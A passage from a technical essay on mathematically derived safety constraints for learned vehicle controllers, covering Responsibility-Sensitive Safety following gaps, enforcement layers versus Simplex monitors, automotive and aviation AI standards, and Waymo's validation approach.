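The table shows the gap when both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and b_min is 5 m/s².

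| Assumed hardest braking of the car in front | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 16.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 31.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 36.6 m |
| No limit | 56.6 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at a rate of up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is sufficient again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. The reasoning resembles that of PS2-RL, because the car stays in states from which a known manoeuvre ends safely.

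An enforcement layer can impose this rule easily. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, so the layer only has to clip the command at the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this depends on how the rules are written. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, one rule could demand acceleration while another demanded braking. The feasible set would then be empty, so a mistake in the specification would also break premise 2.

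*Vision Zero*, a 2019 paper that applies RSS to human driving, describes a car travelling at 10 m/s, 3 cm behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s. An ordinary automatic emergency brake uses a weaker rule than RSS and treats this as safe, because at those speeds the cars would not collide for another three seconds. RSS requires a gap large enough to allow for sudden braking by the car in front.

### Where the assumptions fail

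The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If the rear car keeps the 31.6 m gap, which assumes braking at up to 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 5 m more than that to stop and hits the front car at about 7 m/s. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking would prevent this, but the gap would grow to 56.6 m. With cars 4.5 m long, about 40 per cent fewer could use the lane each hour.

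Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about others. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, instead estimates the values from recorded trajectories, separately for motorways and cities. This makes the model less cautious, but a limit based on recorded braking doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder.

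The formula for a safe following distance can fail even when every value in it is correct. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 5 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives 5 m as a safe gap. But the rear car is faster for the first 2.7 seconds and would gain 6.7 m in that time, so it hits the front car while both are still moving.

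The 2017 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the theorem holds where that is true. However, the same paper suggests a higher b_min for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than human drivers, which makes the excluded case more likely. Koopman and colleagues add a check on the gap when the two speeds are equal, which gives the correct 6.7 m in this example.

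Their other objections concern the road and the vehicles. Tyres share their grip between turning and braking. If they can deliver 5 m/s² in total and a bend uses 3 m/s², √(5² − 3²) = 4 m/s² is left for braking. A 10 per cent downhill slope removes about another 1 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s then rises from 40 m to about 67 m, with no fault in the car. The rear car's brakes may also be hot, wet or worn, and the front car may have unusually good tyres. Using worst-case values for everything would produce a car that few people would want to use.

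Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. This allows shorter gaps between cars on good roads, but the safe set then depends on perception, and the uncertainty lies in whether the car has identified the right region. A car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac would apply the proof for wet tarmac while driving on ice.

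Computer-checked proofs don't remove these problems. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules for cars driving in the same and in opposite directions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. A proof establishes that these conditions prevent collisions under the stated assumptions. Premise 5 depends on whether those assumptions are reasonable, which must be judged separately.

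### A layer inside the network or a monitor outside it

An RSS rule can be built into an enforcement layer or a separate monitor. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the monitor version, known as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally drives the car. When the RSS condition fails, a decision module switches to a simple fallback controller that can carry out the proper response, then switches back once the condition holds with some margin. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the same arrangement for machines that use large general-purpose models, with the switching threshold set partly from test results.

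A layer's main advantage is that the network can learn to work with it, as Yun and colleagues' quadrotor policy did. Reinforcement learning can also train a policy with a monitor in place, because it needs only the rewards and doesn't have to differentiate through the monitor's switch. But a monitor usually intervenes more abruptly. A layer can slightly reduce a car's acceleration, while a monitor that switches to full braking may surprise the driver behind.

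The main advantage of a monitor is that assessors can examine it separately from the network. A layer's guarantee holds for any network weights, but the layer usually runs in the same program and on the same processor as the network, so one memory fault can disable both. A monitor on its own processor can detect that no command has arrived and apply the brakes. Its task is also simpler, since checking whether a command satisfies a linear inequality takes one multiplication per output and a comparison, while finding the nearest feasible command may take a solver.

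A designer can use both the layer and the monitor. If the layer enforces a slightly stricter limit than the monitor checks, small numerical errors in the layer won't trigger the fallback controller. The fallback must still be able to take over at any moment, because a policy trained through a layer, like the quadrotor's, may depend on that layer.

Neither the constraint layer nor a monitor protects against an error in the information that both use. If perception overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the layer may permit braking that is too gentle, and a monitor that applies the same rule to the same estimate will approve the command. Running the monitor on a separate processor does not correct the estimate, so the monitor needs its own sensors.

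Separate sensors help only to the extent that their failures are independent. If two perception systems each fail independently in one hour out of 1,000, both fail in the same hour once in a million hours. If 5 per cent of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, both fail in about one hour out of 20,000, or 50 times as often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say their method can validate sensing to a target of one fatality per billion hours using only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, but it relies on at least two independent subsystems being able to detect any object. The independence of those subsystems therefore needs evidence of its own.

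### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as hardware failures and software bugs, so it would apply to a memory fault that corrupts the layer's constraint matrix. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no such faults can still crash because its software makes a bad decision. ISO 21448 covers hazards in a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that overestimates distances in fog. Koopman and colleagues explain that this standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown. The developer tries to find the unknown unsafe scenarios and reduce the number of known unsafe ones.

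ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI. It calls for an assurance argument specific to each project because, according to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure a low enough risk. It applies both to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs an argument too.

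Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the process to a network that detects stop signs. The network must detect a sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, including its top speed and its braking in bad conditions. A car travelling at 20 m/s, for instance, can stop within 80 metres by braking gently at 2.5 m/s². The requirements also limit false detections, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

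The developer then has to show that the training data suit these requirements. In Hawkins's example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds artificial images of heavy rain, which the data lack. People who did not develop the network assemble the data for the final tests. In those tests, the network meets its accuracy target up to a certain density of haze. A requirement of 95 per cent accuracy per frame does not rule out a run of errors. Ten misses in a row would be extremely rare if misses were independent, but a branch in front of a sign can hide it in every frame.

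An enforcement layer would count as an architectural measure under ISO/PAS 8800, and the developer would have to argue that it is effective. Two other requirements that Hawkins lists are relevant to layers. Developers must assess how the car's computer differs from the one used in development, which covers rounding and timing deadlines. They must also report any inputs for which the component doesn't meet its requirements. For a layer, these would include states where the feasible set is empty or the matrix loses rank.

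UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, likewise centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a particular technology.

### Guidance for aviation

Aviation engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for a monitor paired with a fallback controller. ASTM International's standard practice for it, F3269, describes how to keep a complex aircraft function within safe bounds.

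The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI and published a first proposal in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, the agency has not yet responded, and a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human involvement, neither of which the previous edition addressed. A controller such as PS2-RL would fall into both categories, so the guidance most relevant to it is still a draft.

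In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects. Developers must show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, data checks and monitoring after deployment, all of which must connect to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes to use. A proof about an enforcement layer could therefore form part of the evidence, but nothing suggests it would be sufficient.

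EASA also expects some of this evidence to be incomplete. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes a part of EASA's framework that addresses the risk remaining when developers can't fully assure or explain a learned component. Monitors and enforcement layers would fit there. EASA says AI tools that organisations use in their work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. This would suit an AI system that writes proofs about a layer, as long as a trusted program checks every proof.

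### What the proof contributes to a safety case

The table sketches part of a safety case for a car that follows another under an RSS limit. It assumes the designers have proved that the layer returns a feasible command.

| Claim | Contribution of the layer's proof | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every command obeys the limit calculated from the estimates | Complete in exact arithmetic | Bounds on rounding, verified code, timing on the car's computer |
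| A permitted command always exists | Partial, if full braking is always allowed | Analysis of conflicts with other constraints |
| The car slows down as commanded | None | Brake and tyre tests in all intended road conditions |
| The estimated gap and speeds are accurate enough | None | Tests on representative data, monitoring in use |
| The car in front brakes no harder than assumed | None | Traffic data, values set by a regulator |
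| The constraints cover every serious hazard | None | Hazard analysis, simulation, experience on the road |

Because of the proof, the first two rows stay valid without new tests if developers retrain the part of the network that chooses commands. If they retrain the perception network, they have to test the estimates again, and the proof doesn't reduce that work.

### Practice on the road

Mathematically derived constraints have already been used in real vehicles. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of automated cars. Their paper describes RSS as safety-checking logic, which is closer to a monitor than to a layer inside a network. The hardware tests of enforcement layers described earlier, such as RAYEN on a four-legged robot and BarrierNet on a full-size car, were research demonstrations.

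Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also checks its network's output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is itself based on AI. It checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not say in either account that the layer projects trajectories into a feasible set or has been proved correct.

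A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody has written down as inequalities, which would help with premise 5. But it can also make mistakes, including missing breaches of limits that engineers can write down, unless conventional code enforces those limits. Waymo calls the layer independent, yet its 2025 account describes a single component, the World Decoder, that generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. An error in that component, or in the perception networks that feed it, could affect both. Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar makes it less likely that a single sensor's failure hides an object, but it does not remove errors in the software they share.

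Some of Waymo's competitors aim for a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and reports that they describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. They hope that more data and better models will make self-driving cars possible sooner. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Thirumalai gave no figures to support this. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo favours would benefit Waymo because of its head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove the company wrong.

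The technical disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Waymo has also replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, because the modules became impossible to maintain and it wanted to learn what matters from data rather than rely on human assumptions. It trains its model end to end, with gradients passing through every part. The difference is that Waymo's model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the validation layer can check. An RSS constraint needs the same kind of information. A developer of an end-to-end system could add these outputs, but would then have to show that they match what the network responds to.

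Waymo's strongest published evidence is its record on the road. In an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) found 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than for human drivers in the same areas. Unlike a proof about a constraint layer, this record tests the complete system, including perception and unwritten rules. But it is weaker evidence about very rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assume an average speed of 30 mph. At that speed, 220 million miles take about 7.3 million hours, in which human drivers would have about seven fatal accidents. Showing a rate 1,000 times lower would take some 30 billion miles, and in principle those miles would have to be driven again whenever the driving software changed.

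Waymo therefore doesn't rely on mileage alone. Its *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before each major change, such as a safety-relevant software update or expansion to a new city. In applying them, Waymo combines measurements with expert judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The criteria support a broader safety case, and Waymo acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to build one.
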